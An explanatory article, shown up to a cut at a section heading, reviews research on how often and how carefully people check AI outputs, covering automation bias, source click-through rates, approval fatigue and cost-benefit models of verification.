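# How much checking effort human reviewers actually spend on AI outputs

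## What checking an AI output involves and how it is measured

Human review of AI output means that a person looks at what an AI system has produced, such as an answer, a block of code or a draft diagnosis, and decides whether to accept it. Many plans for using AI safely rely on this step. During training, developers pay people, called raters or annotators, to judge, compare or label outputs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these judgments to train the model. Once a system is in use, companies and public bodies rely on review when, for example, a programmer approves a command or a doctor signs a report. Research on scalable oversight develops methods, often using AI assistance, that let people supervise systems whose work they cannot easily judge alone. How much protection any of this gives depends on how much checking people actually do.

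Opening the sources linked from an AI answer doesn't always settle whether the answer is correct. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google's AI Overview, the generated summary at the top of a results page, gave the year 1987 and linked to three websites. The museum opened on 11 May 1986. A reader has to decide whether to check the answer, and The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes what the links contained. One was a Facebook page where Marley's daughter had posted photos of a visit, with no opening date. Another was a travel blog that was vague about the date, and the third was a Wikipedia entry that gave both 1986 and 1987. A reader who opened all three would, at best, have come to doubt the answer.

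To stop an error, the reader has to check the answer, notice that something is wrong, and act on it. The error in the Marley answer is hard to notice. The Star also reports one that is easy to notice. Asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the AI Overview found no record of his induction, but linked to the organisation's own site, which lists him. One click reveals the error, so catching it depends almost entirely on whether the reader clicks. A reader can also notice a problem and still not correct it. In the Marley case, someone who finds both dates on Wikipedia may well keep 1987 because it matches the AI's answer.

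The chance of stopping an error is the product of the three steps:

P(error stopped) = P(check) × P(notice the error, given a check) × P(act, given it was noticed)

In a hypothetical example, if people check 10% of wrong answers, notice the error in half of those they check, and act on 90% of the errors they notice, they stop 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.045, or 4.5% of the errors. Acting on every error they notice would raise this only to 5%, while checking 20% of wrong answers instead of 10% would raise it to 9%. People who check only 10% of wrong answers cannot stop more than 10% of the errors, however good they become at noticing and acting on them.

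The checking rate is the share of AI outputs on which a reviewer makes any observable check, such as opening a source or running a test. The catch rate is the share of wrong or dangerous outputs that a reviewer stops or corrects. Published checking rates can't go straight into the formula, because they usually cover all outputs and the formula uses the rate on wrong ones. If people check 10% of all outputs but 30% of the wrong ones, because wrong answers sometimes look odd, the product triples to 13.5%. If the errors are fluent and come with a tidy citation, people could check them less often than other outputs, which would lower the product. The formula also leaves out errors that people catch from memory, as when a reviewer attended the museum's opening and doesn't need to open a link.

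### Automation bias, complacency and overreliance

Psychologists were studying failures at each of these steps long before chatbots, in people who worked with autopilots and automated plants. In process control, automation took over the routine work and left the operator to watch the system and step in when it failed. By the early 1980s, researchers were pointing out that this is a bad division of labour, because watching is exhausting and the operator loses the daily practice needed to step in. Aviation researchers found a similar problem as cockpits became computerised. This work gave rise to the terms "complacency", which means monitoring an automated system less than its actual error rate warrants, and "automation bias", which is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. Automation bias leads to errors of omission, where a person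 misses a problem because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong recommendation.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found complacency mainly when people had several tasks at once and the manual tasks competed with the automated one for attention. Experts and novices both showed it, and simple practice did not remove it. Automation bias also affected both groups, and training or instructions did not prevent it. They concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both.

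Complacency is hard to establish because it means checking a system less than its error rate justifies. A person who rarely checks a system that rarely fails may be dividing their attention sensibly. To call that person complacent, a researcher has to know the error rate, judge how much checking it justifies, and compare that with how much the person checks. Some automation experiments have measured how much people check by counting their checks.

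Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, whether the person never looked, looked and missed the error, or saw it and let it go. It is an outcome, while complacency and automation bias are explanations for it. Complacency mostly affects the first factor in the formula, while automation bias can lower all three. The opposite of overreliance is under-reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as rejecting AI advice that is correct.

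### Five ways to measure checking

The cheapest way to measure checking is to ask people. In the Reuters Institute's six-country survey for *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 33% of those who had seen AI answers in search said they always or often click the links. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used browsing records from 900 US adults and found clicks on the AI summary's links in 1% of visits to pages with a summary. If a third of people clicked even half the time, and searched about as much as everyone else, Pew's figure would be around 16%. The two sources cover different countries and months, so the gap is not an exact measure of exaggeration, but those differences seem unlikely to account for all of it. The Reuters Institute warns that reported and actual behaviour may differ, and across research on digital media, self-reported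 use correlates only moderately with logged use.

Surveys also tend to report the share of people who check AI outputs rather than the share of outputs they check. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy. That figure can't be converted into a checking rate, because an employee who skips one check in fifty and an employee who skips them all could both be in the 66%. A more basic problem is that people cannot report the errors they missed. When Ryser and colleagues asked 192 people, most of them in Germany and Switzerland, about false AI answers, one replied, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

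Click and hover logs don't rely on people's memory, but they define checking narrowly. Pew Research Center inferred a click from the next address a person visited and matched it against only the first three links in each summary, although 88% of summaries cited three or more sources. It collected the summaries in April by re-running searches people had made in March, so the text and links may have differed from what those people saw. A person who checked by asking a colleague or reading headlines further down the results page left no click.

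Logs can overcount as well. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) recorded a check whenever a participant moved the mouse over a citation number, which happened on 193 of 1,976 answers. Hovering showed only the source's web address, so these checks involved at most a glance at that address. People may also click on a source for reasons other than checking. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports Reuters Institute survey data in which 44% of the chatbot users who click through to sources do so to verify facts, and the others may just want to read more.

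Time per item is useful mainly for showing that a reviewer did not check an output. At 240 words a minute, a 600-word answer takes two and a half minutes to read, so a reviewer who approves it in ten seconds cannot have read it all. A longer time does not show that a check took place, because a reviewer who takes five minutes may have been comparing sources or answering email. Even when reviewers spend the extra time working, their accuracy may not improve. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, timed 416 raters on tasks such as spotting unsafe plans and deceptive answers, and found that large increases in completion time did not consistently improve accuracy.

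None of these three methods measures whether reviewers catch errors. To measure that, a researcher has to know which outputs are wrong. One way is to use seeded errors, which are known errors placed among ordinary items to measure or maintain a reviewer's attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of this kind for the company's coding agent, in which 13.6% of paid testers caught a planted dangerous command. Seeding measures the catch rate directly, but only for the kind of error planted, which may be easier or harder to spot than the errors a system makes by itself. People may look harder than usual if they know someone is evaluating them, or less hard if their own files are not at risk. A low catch rate also doesn't show whether testers failed to read the command or read it without seeing the danger, and those two problems need quite different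 remedies.

The remaining method uses the AI's mistakes. Researchers give people AI advice on questions with known answers and compute the override rate, which is the share of wrong recommendations that a person rejects. The denominator matters a great deal, because a rate based on all trials also counts rejections of correct advice. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right on 75% of trials, and participants overrode its advice on 30.5% of all trials. Of those 30.5 percentage points, 20.8 were overrides of correct advice and only 9.7 were overrides of wrong advice. Participants therefore rejected about 39% of the wrong advice (9.7 out of 25) and about 28% of the correct advice (20.8 out of 75), so they could tell the two apart, but only weakly. They accepted correct advice or rejected wrong advice in 63.9% of trials, compared with the 75% they would have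 achieved by always following the AI.

Some experiments measure how much advice influences people by collecting an answer before and after they see it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two such measures. The switch fraction is how often people drop their first answer for the AI's. The weight of advice is how far they move towards the AI's answer on a scale. Someone who first guesses 100, sees 200 from the AI and settles on 150 has moved halfway, for a weight of 0.5. Neither measure shows whether people were right to change their answer, so researchers have to compute both separately for right and wrong advice. Asking for a first answer also changes the behaviour being measured, because it is a form of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes people think before they can accept an AI answer. Most products have no such step, so people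 may override the AI more often in the laboratory than in everyday use. The AI's errors are also far more frequent in these experiments than in many real deployments, and participants know that their whole job is to judge the advice.

### Why approval rates and overall accuracy mislead

Outside the laboratory there is usually no answer key, and what a company has is an approval rate. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic suspects that many of them click through by reflex, which would fit approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a person answers many similar requests for permission. The company also grants that most of the prompts are probably for safe commands, and that concession matters, because a careful reviewer would approve safe commands too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 requests in 1,000 are dangerous:

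| | Careful reviewer | Inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests rejected (of 10) | 9 | 1 |
| Harmless requests rejected (of 990) | 21 | 29 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 10% |

Each reviewer turns down 30 requests, mostly for reasons unrelated to danger, such as a change of mind about the task. Their approval rates are identical, but one catches nine times as many dangerous requests as the other.

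When errors are common, an approval rate limits how high the catch rate can be. If reviewers reject 3% of requests and 10% of requests are dangerous, they catch at most 30% of the dangerous ones, and the approval rate alone proves a serious failure. If only 1% are dangerous, the reviewers could be catching any share of them, from none to all. A high rejection rate doesn't show how many errors reviewers catch either. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents, which suggests that they engage with plans more than with single commands, but people reject plans they don't want as well as plans that are wrong.

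Overall accuracy looks like a safer measure, since it needs an answer key, yet it can hide the same failure. Suppose a reviewer handles 100 AI answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, under an old interface and then under a new one (again with invented numbers):

| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Right AI answers accepted (of 80) | 60 | 66 |
| Wrong AI answers corrected (of 20) | 10 | 4 |
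| Overall accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Catch rate | 50% | 20% |

The new interface makes the reviewer more inclined to agree with the AI. The reviewer gets six more answers right where the AI was right and six fewer where it was wrong. Because the AI's wrong answers are the minority, a large fall in the catch rate lowers overall accuracy only slightly, and the effect shrinks as the AI improves. If the AI were right 95% of the time, a fall in the catch rate from 50% to zero would lower overall accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points.

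Shi and colleagues found this pattern in real data. Groups of three raters, voting on each question without help, were right 62.5% of the time. Accuracy was 61.7% when AI offered raters three candidate answers with short rationales, and 64.5% when a model split the task into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. On the questions the model got wrong when working alone, however, the raters' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with the first kind of help and from 36.2% to 21.8% with the second. On the questions the model got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 and 11.5 points, respectively. These comparisons between conditions do not prove that the help caused the changes. The figures are also not strictly catch rates, because the unaided raters never saw an AI answer to reject.

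On one set of detailed plans for an AI agent, the raters in Shi and colleagues' study recognised safe plans better when they had help, but unsafe plans less well. Their accuracy on the unsafe plans fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the candidate answers and to 84.9% with the divided task. This is a bad trade-off wherever missed errors do more harm than false alarms.

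## Why people check or skip: cost, stakes and past experience

Reviewers give up time when they check, and if the AI is usually right, most checks find nothing. Whether a check is worth the time depends on the chance of an error, the chance of finding it and the harm it would do. A simple decision rule puts these together. A check pays when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that checking reveals the error, L is the loss that catching the error avoids, and c is the cost of the check. The left-hand side is what a check saves on average.

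Suppose an AI drafts invoices, 5% of them contain an error that would cost $100, and a check finds 60% of the errors. Each check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.60 × $100 = $3, which buys six minutes of a reviewer's time at $30 an hour. If a better model lowers the error rate to 1%, a check saves only 60 cents, which buys 72 seconds. If the reviewer also personally bears only a tenth of the loss, the check is worth six cents to them, or about seven seconds of their time. Few people could read an invoice properly in seven seconds, so a reviewer who approves it unread may be acting sensibly given their own incentives. The company would still want them to spend up to 72 seconds on it.

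The rule can also favour a quick glance when a longer check isn't worth doing. With the 1% error rate and the full $100 loss, a two-minute check costs $1 and saves 60 cents on average. A ten-second glance costs about eight cents and, if it finds only one error in ten, saves ten cents on average. A reviewer who followed the rule would glance at every invoice and miss nine errors in ten.

Better AI can even lead to more errors getting through. Say a check takes two minutes and again finds 60% of errors that cost $100 each:

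| | AI wrong 2% of the time | AI wrong 1.6% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average saving from a check | $1.20 | $0.96 |
| Cost of a check | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| What the reviewer does | Checks | Skips |
| Errors in 1,000 invoices | 20 | 16 |
| Errors caught | 12 | 0 |
| Errors that get through | 8 | 16 |

The second AI makes fewer errors, but twice as many get through because the reviewer doesn't check its work. Checking all 1,000 of its invoices would cost $1,000 and save $960.

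That conclusion depends on the average error costing $100. If one error in a hundred costs $10,000 and the rest cost $100, the average is $199, and checking the second AI's invoices saves $1.91 per invoice, nearly twice the cost of the check. But a reviewer who has never seen one of the expensive errors has little reason to include them in the estimate.

### Effort and reward

If people weigh effort against reward like this, they should accept fewer wrong AI answers when checking is easier or the reward for being right is larger. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested both predictions in five online experiments with 731 people. Participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the AI's answer, while others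 also saw its route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so people could find the error by tracing the line.

On small mazes (10 by 10 squares), the drawn route did not change how often people accepted wrong answers. Those mazes are easy to solve without help, so the route saved little effort. On the largest mazes (50 by 50), people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's choice of exit. The researchers had expected the same effect on the medium mazes, but those results were inconclusive.

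The format of the route also mattered. When the AI gave its route in words ("left, up, right"), people had to map each word onto the maze, and they accepted wrong answers about as often as people with no explanation. The words held the same information as the line, so this is fairly direct evidence that the effort of checking matters. In the easiest version, the line turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. The test was small, and each person saw only about three wrong answers. The blue marking also required the experimenters to know where each error was, which the designer of a real AI product usually doesn't.

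Vasconcelos and colleagues paid 114 people either 1 cent or 50 cents for each large maze they got right. People accepted fewer wrong answers at the higher rate. Drawing the route, which made answers easier to check, had a larger effect than raising the reward (model estimates of 2.47 and 0.93), though 50 cents is still a small sum. In the last experiment, people could give up some of their pay to be shown the route. They gave up more on medium mazes than on small ones, and more for a drawn route than for a written one, as the rule would predict.

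These results may not carry over well to reading. Before the maze experiments, the team had started two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages with the relevant text highlighted. The effects looked small, and the team stopped early. It attributes this to people being able to skim even the long passages, so that highlighting saved them little work. That explanation is consistent with the rule, but the team came up with it after seeing the results, and what most reviewers of AI output check is much more like text than like a maze.

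### When the AI gets better

The invoice example suggests that people check an AI less when it is more accurate. Dell'Acqua makes the same argument with a formal model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. A recruiter can either follow the machine's signal about a candidate or put in effort to find out the truth, and does so only when the signal leaves enough doubt. The recruiter makes no mistakes if the machine is useless, because they always investigate, or if it is perfect, because they always follow a correct signal. Mistakes happen in between, when the machine is good enough to trust but still sometimes wrong.

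Dell'Acqua then ran an experiment with 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 job applications on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so each had a right answer. Each recruiter was randomly given either no AI or one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was. After 12 practice applications with feedback, the recruiters judged the remaining 32 without feedback, for their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

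Recruiters followed about 74% of the better AI's recommendations and 53% of the worse one's. Those without AI spent 20.2 seconds on each application. Those with the better AI spent about the same time, so the paper's title overstates the result a little. Those with the worse AI spent about ten seconds longer, which fits the idea that people look harder when they expect more errors. It isn't clear what they did with the extra time, because they did not click open significantly more of each application.

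The effect on accuracy is weaker. Recruiters made the right decision 72.3% of the time without AI, about 74.4% of the time with the better AI and about 75.4% with the worse one. The one-point difference between the two AIs could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also took account of how confident recruiters were, they scored about 0.2 points higher with the worse AI, a borderline difference (p between 0.05 and 0.06). Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the result on time. He also points out that the instructions described the two AIs in different words as well as different numbers, so recruiters may have been responding to the words. The instructions said the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the other had performed "well" and made "some mistakes".

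The similar accuracy probably hides very different catch rates. Dell'Acqua's averages for accuracy and for following advice are enough to work out rough override rates:

| | Better AI (85% right) | Worse AI (75% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | about 52% | about 95% |
| Right recommendations overridden | about 22% | about 31% |
| Errors corrected per 100 applications | 8 | 24 |
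| Right answers spoiled per 100 applications | 18 | 23 |

Recruiters let through about half of the better AI's mistakes and hardly any of the worse one's. This could be because people check less carefully when the AI is good, or because the better AI's mistakes were harder to spot. The two AIs made different mistakes, so recruiters could have missed more of the better one's while trying just as hard.

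The last row shows a cost that the decision rule ignores, which is that a reviewer can turn a right answer into a wrong one. With the better AI, recruiters spoiled more than twice as many answers as they corrected. As Collins notes, a company that followed this AI every time would have been right 85% of the time, against about 74% with recruiters involved. Dell'Acqua's formal model misses this because it assumes that a recruiter who makes the effort is always right, whereas the recruiters working without AI were wrong more than a quarter of the time. To include such mistakes, the rule needs another term:

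p × d × L − (1 − p) × f × M > c

where f is the chance that the reviewer overturns a right answer and M is what that costs. If the two kinds of mistake cost the same, the left-hand side was negative for recruiters with the better AI, so their checking would not have paid even if their time had been free.

People also hand over decisions less readily than they should under the rule. Recruiters with the near-perfect AI knew it was right more than 99% of the time, yet they rejected about 15% of its recommendations and spent nearly as long on each application as people with no AI. They may have enjoyed using their own judgement, or felt they should do something for their hourly pay.

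### Steady performance and rare errors

Most reviewers, unlike Dell'Acqua's recruiters, don't know the AI's error rate and have to guess it from experience. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system watched for malfunctions, and they had to step in when it missed one. For some people, the system caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between high and low every ten minutes.

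After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people with the alternating one. The decision rule doesn't easily explain this. The alternating system's average reliability lay between the two constant levels, so average error rates can't be the whole reason. People seem to watch a system less once it behaves predictably, and the changes in reliability may have kept the other group alert. This drop in attention is a concern for AI products because they can perform steadily for weeks on routine work and then fail on an unusual case.

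When monitoring was the only task, people noticed failures very efficiently, however reliable the system was. This fits the rule well, because people give up little by watching the system when they have nothing else to do, and more when watching means neglecting the steering. Reviewers whose employers expect them to do other work while approving AI outputs face the same trade-off as the people who also had to steer.

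Seeing an AI fail can make people check it more, as Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008). Their 24 participants ran a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers counted how many of the system parameters needed to verify each diagnosis a participant inspected before accepting it. Participants generally inspected too few. Those who had met wrong diagnoses in training inspected more than those who had only heard that the aid could fail, but still not all of them. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, the people who followed it tended to be those who had checked least.

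Both groups in the training experiment knew that errors were possible. A warning that "AI can make mistakes" gives reviewers the same kind of knowledge, and the experiment suggests that it prompts less checking than experiencing an actual mistake. But as AI improves, reviewers will see fewer mistakes in their ordinary work, so they will have less of the experience that makes them check.

People are also more likely to miss errors that are rare, even when they do look. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), asked people to look for tools in cluttered images similar to X-rays of luggage. When half of the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of them. When only 1% did, they missed 30%. The tools were equally visible in both cases, but people who rarely found one stopped searching sooner. In terms of the rule, d fell because p fell. A reviewer's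 chance of noticing an error in a paragraph may not fall by the same amount, but it would be risky to assume that someone who catches 93% of errors when they are common will catch the same share when they are rare.

Better AI therefore reduces the value of checking more than the invoice example suggests, because that example kept d at 60% for every error rate. If reviewers find 60% of errors at an error rate of 5% but only 45% at a rate of 1%, a check at the 1% rate saves 45 cents instead of 60, so checks become worth skipping even sooner as AI improves.

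### What thorough checking costs

The maze experiments measured small amounts of effort, and real work takes much longer to check. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) recorded 21 programmers as they wrote code with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests the next lines as they type. Right after the session, the programmers watched the recording and labelled what they had been doing. They spent 22.4% of their time thinking about or verifying suggestions, more than on any other activity, including writing new code (14%). Checking and editing suggestions together took 34.3%.

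The study also shows why it's easy to underestimate checking. Programmers sometimes accepted a suggestion planning to check it later, for example because they wanted to see the rest of the function. In 53% of these cases they verified it immediately after accepting it. The average check on these suggestions lasted 3.3 seconds if only the time before acceptance is counted, but 15.2 seconds if the later checking is included. Programmers were also much more likely to edit a suggestion if they had put off checking it (53%, against 18% if they had verified it first), so an acceptance in the log often wasn't their final decision.

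In 2022, Copilot offered a few lines at a time, but programmers now supervise agents that change many files and run commands. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use such agents. Most said agents had reduced their workload, but many still found supervising them mentally demanding. The survey doesn't report a share of time comparable to the Copilot figure, but it suggests that checking still takes effort.

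The best figures for longer pieces of work come from *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Experienced professionals in 44 occupations set tasks from their own jobs, and other experts compared the AI's work with a human's. On a set of 220 tasks, doing the work took a professional 404 minutes on average and cost $361. Carefully reviewing the AI's version took 109 minutes, more than a quarter as long, and cost $86.

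Patwardhan and colleagues used these figures to estimate how much time AI saves if an expert reviews each result and redoes the task when the result isn't good enough:

expected time = AI time + review time + (1 − w) × human time

where w is the share of tasks on which the AI's work beats the human's. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had a w of 39%. It finished tasks about 90 times faster than a person, but with review and redoing included, the expert worked only 1.12 times faster than without AI. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, using AI was slower than not using it.

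Newer, better models than GPT-5 reduce the time spent redoing work, but not necessarily the time spent reviewing it. Even if the expert accepted every result, the review and the AI's few minutes of work would still take about 113 minutes, so the expert could be at most about 3.6 times faster. Skipping the review would restore the full 90-fold speedup. As AI improves, review takes up a larger share of the remaining time, and the temptation to skip it grows.

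The review times come from experts grading work for a benchmark, which may take longer than deciding whether a colleague's report is good enough to send. The times cover the experts' first look at each task, and a manager who knows the project would probably be faster. The 404 minutes come from the professionals' own estimates, which other experts reviewed.

The $86 cost can still help estimate when a thorough review pays for itself. Other experts rated the tasks that GPT-5 had lost and judged about 3% of its failures to be catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. That is at most about 1.8% of all its work. If a review caught all of these errors and nothing else, it would pay for itself only where a catastrophic error costs more than about $4,700. An error in medicine or law could easily cost that much, while one in a slide deck probably wouldn't. However, a review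 would also find ordinary mistakes, which were more common.

Checking takes so long partly because it has no natural end. *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at the Georgia Institute of Technology, on this point. People generally know when their own writing is done, but when they check someone else's work, they don't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like, so they have to decide for themselves when to stop. In the decision rule, c is a known number, but a reviewer who opens a long AI report often doesn't know whether checking it will take ten minutes or two hours.

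### Habit, fluency and lost skill

The rule also assumes that people decide each time whether to check, but once approval fatigue sets in, they accept requests out of habit. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who didn't. If knowing about incidents made people expect more errors or bigger losses, the rule would predict the opposite. Heavy users of agents may both hear about more incidents and have stronger habits, which could explain the result, but a survey can't establish that.

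Fluent writing can make reviewers underestimate the chance of an error. They rarely know how likely a particular answer is to be wrong, so they have to judge partly by how it looks. Suppose 5% of the drafts in the invoice example are wrong, but the drafts look so tidy that the reviewer guesses 1%. Even if the reviewer applies the rule correctly, they will spend up to 72 seconds on a check worth up to six minutes.

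Finally, relying on AI may reduce a reviewer's ability to find errors, which the rule treats as fixed. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes a study in which 67 people judged over four weeks whether news headlines and their images were genuine. With a chatbot's help, they were 21% more accurate. But when they judged new items without it in week four, their accuracy was 15 percentage points lower than before the study began. The researchers classed a fifth of the participants as having gradually moved from relying on themselves to passively accepting the AI's answers.

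The study was small and used only about 50 news items. The 15-point fall compares people with their own earlier scores, so boredom with the task might account for some of it. Even so, a loss of skill on this scale would make checking less worthwhile. In the invoice example, if d fell from 60% to 45%, a check at the 5% error rate would save $2.25 instead of $3. People who skipped checks would get worse at checking, which would give them more reason to skip. They might not notice the decline, since about a quarter of the participants thought they were getting better at spotting fake news.

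## How often people open the sources behind AI answers

Opening a linked source is one of the easiest ways to check an AI answer, but browsing logs show that people rarely do it. In March 2025, the 900 US adults in Pew Research Center's browsing data made 68,879 different Google searches, of which 12,593 produced an AI summary. They clicked a link in the summary in only 1% of their visits to those results pages. This slightly overstates how often they did so, because when the same link also appeared in the ordinary results below the summary, the researchers counted a click on either as a click on the summary.

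People can also check a summary by opening one of the ordinary results. They clicked on one in 8% of visits to pages with a summary. Counting the links in the summary itself, they opened a link in about 9% of visits. In another 26%, they ended their browsing session. In the remaining 65% or so, they kept searching Google or went to a site that wasn't among the links, and some of them may have been checking what they had just read. On pages without a summary, people clicked on a result in 15% of visits and ended their session in 16%.

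Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analyzed these data further in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, using 91,121 visits to search pages and controlling for the type of query and each person's tendency to click. People still clicked on fewer results when a summary appeared, although the difference was smaller for longer queries. The team doesn't claim that the summaries caused the drop. Google shows summaries more often for questions, and people may need fewer clicks to settle a question whether or not there is a summary. The team also points out that a phone may show no sources until the user taps "Show more", which adds a step to checking them.

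The 1% could understate how often people check the summaries they read, since many people probably scroll past them. But even if people read only a quarter of the summaries on their screens, and all the clicks came from that quarter, they would have clicked on 4% of the ones they read. The data are also from an early period, and people may have changed how they treat summaries as they got used to them. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 59% of US adults saw summaries often or extremely often in August 2026, up from 45% in 2025.

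### Citations and trust

A citation may affect how much people believe an answer even if they rarely open the source. Ding and colleagues tested this in March 2024 with 303 people recruited online. Each person asked a chatbot ten questions of their own choosing and received answers of up to three sentences, written by ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned people to see zero, one or five citations, each shown as a small number. After every answer, participants rated how much they trusted it from 1 to 10.

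Some participants got valid citations and others got random ones, which the system took from earlier participants' questions. The valid citations were pages the system found by running a Google search on the answer after ChatGPT had written it, so they were relevant to the answer but weren't its sources.

Participants hovered over a citation on 193 answers, or 9.77% of those that had one. Hovering showed them only the citation's web address. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 (42.1%) checked at least one answer this way, and those 83 checked an average of 2.3 of their ten answers. If every answer had had the same independent 9.77% chance of being checked, about 64% of people would have checked at least once, so some people were clearly more inclined to check than others. People with five citations were more likely to check than people with one, but they also had more citation numbers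 to hover over by accident.

Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and five citations raised trust no more than one did. The researchers assigned the citations at random, so this is reasonable evidence that citations cause people to trust an answer more. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the test comparing the three groups treated about 3,000 ratings as independent when they came from only 303 people.

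Even random citations raised trust, though less than valid ones did. The two kinds looked identical until a participant hovered over them, and people checked only about a tenth of the answers, so some of the gap in trust between valid and random citations may be due to chance. More importantly, a citation can make an answer more convincing to people who never look at it, whether or not it supports the answer.

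People who checked a citation gave the answer a lower trust rating. This is only a correlation, because participants decided for themselves whether to check. They may have checked because they already doubted the answer, which is what the team expected from the theory that trusting someone means not monitoring them. But seeing an irrelevant web address could also have lowered their trust, or some questions may have produced answers that people both doubted and wanted to look into. To test whether checking itself lowers trust, researchers would have to have people open the sources for randomly chosen answers.

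The Reuters Institute's six-country survey found the opposite. Among people who trust AI search answers, 46% say they always or often click through to the sources, compared with 20% of people who distrust the answers. The institute suggests people use the links to learn more, or come to trust the answers after seeing that the sources match. Both findings could be right, because the survey compares people and the experiment compares answers. Someone who generally trusts AI answers may click on many links and still click most when a particular answer looks odd.

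### Chatbots, research tools and finished documents

People don't open many more sources when their task is to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to use nine chatbots, study the answers and evaluate their accuracy. The instructions didn't mention references. ChatGPT had the highest rates of hovering over references and clicking on them, at about 22% and 12%.

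The students were still satisfied, giving most of the chatbots more than 4 out of 5. They often agreed with answers without looking at the references, even with Qwen, whose references the researchers had rated least accurate. Twelve students from one university can't establish a general rate, and they had little personal reason to care about questions such as why leaves change colour in the fall. Presenting sources better may not get people to read them, either. *Seeing to Think?* (2026) tested several source layouts and found that participants clicked through to the full text less than once per round with each layout.

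Sources get more attention in tools for researchers. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) analysed 258,935 queries to Asta, an AI research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI. Clicking a citation in an Asta report opens a card with supporting excerpts from the paper and a link to the paper's page. Users engaged more with this evidence as they gained experience.

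That may not conflict with the finding that people watch an automated system less once they have seen it perform steadily, because researchers often come to Asta to find papers, and a click may just mean that they have found one. Haddad and colleagues use clicks on papers as a sign of satisfaction, and users who clicked were more likely to come back. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, checking was associated with lower trust.

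AI also produces whole documents and programs, which may have no links to click. The *AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) looked for signs of checking in what users typed to Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. An AI model labeled 9,830 conversations from one week in January, including 1,209 in which Claude had produced an artifact, such as a document, an app or a piece of code. Users gave more direction in these conversations than in the others, and were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal. But they were 3.7 points less likely to check facts, 5.2 points less likely to identify missing context and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

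One explanation is that polished work looks finished, so people see less need to question it. Another is that factual precision matters less in some of these tasks, such as designing a web page. A third is that people check the work outside the chat, by running the code, opening the app or sending the draft to a colleague. Chat logs don't record these checks, and artifacts are the outputs that people can most easily test this way. The logs therefore probably miss more checks on artifacts than on ordinary answers, which could account for some or all of the 3.7-point difference.

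The sample also leaves out people who took Claude's first answer and left, since Anthropic included only conversations with several exchanges. Within the sample, users who built on Claude's replies were 5.6 times as likely to question its reasoning as users who didn't. The users who built on replies may be more careful, but anyone also has more chances to ask a question in a longer conversation.

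### Why surveys give higher figures

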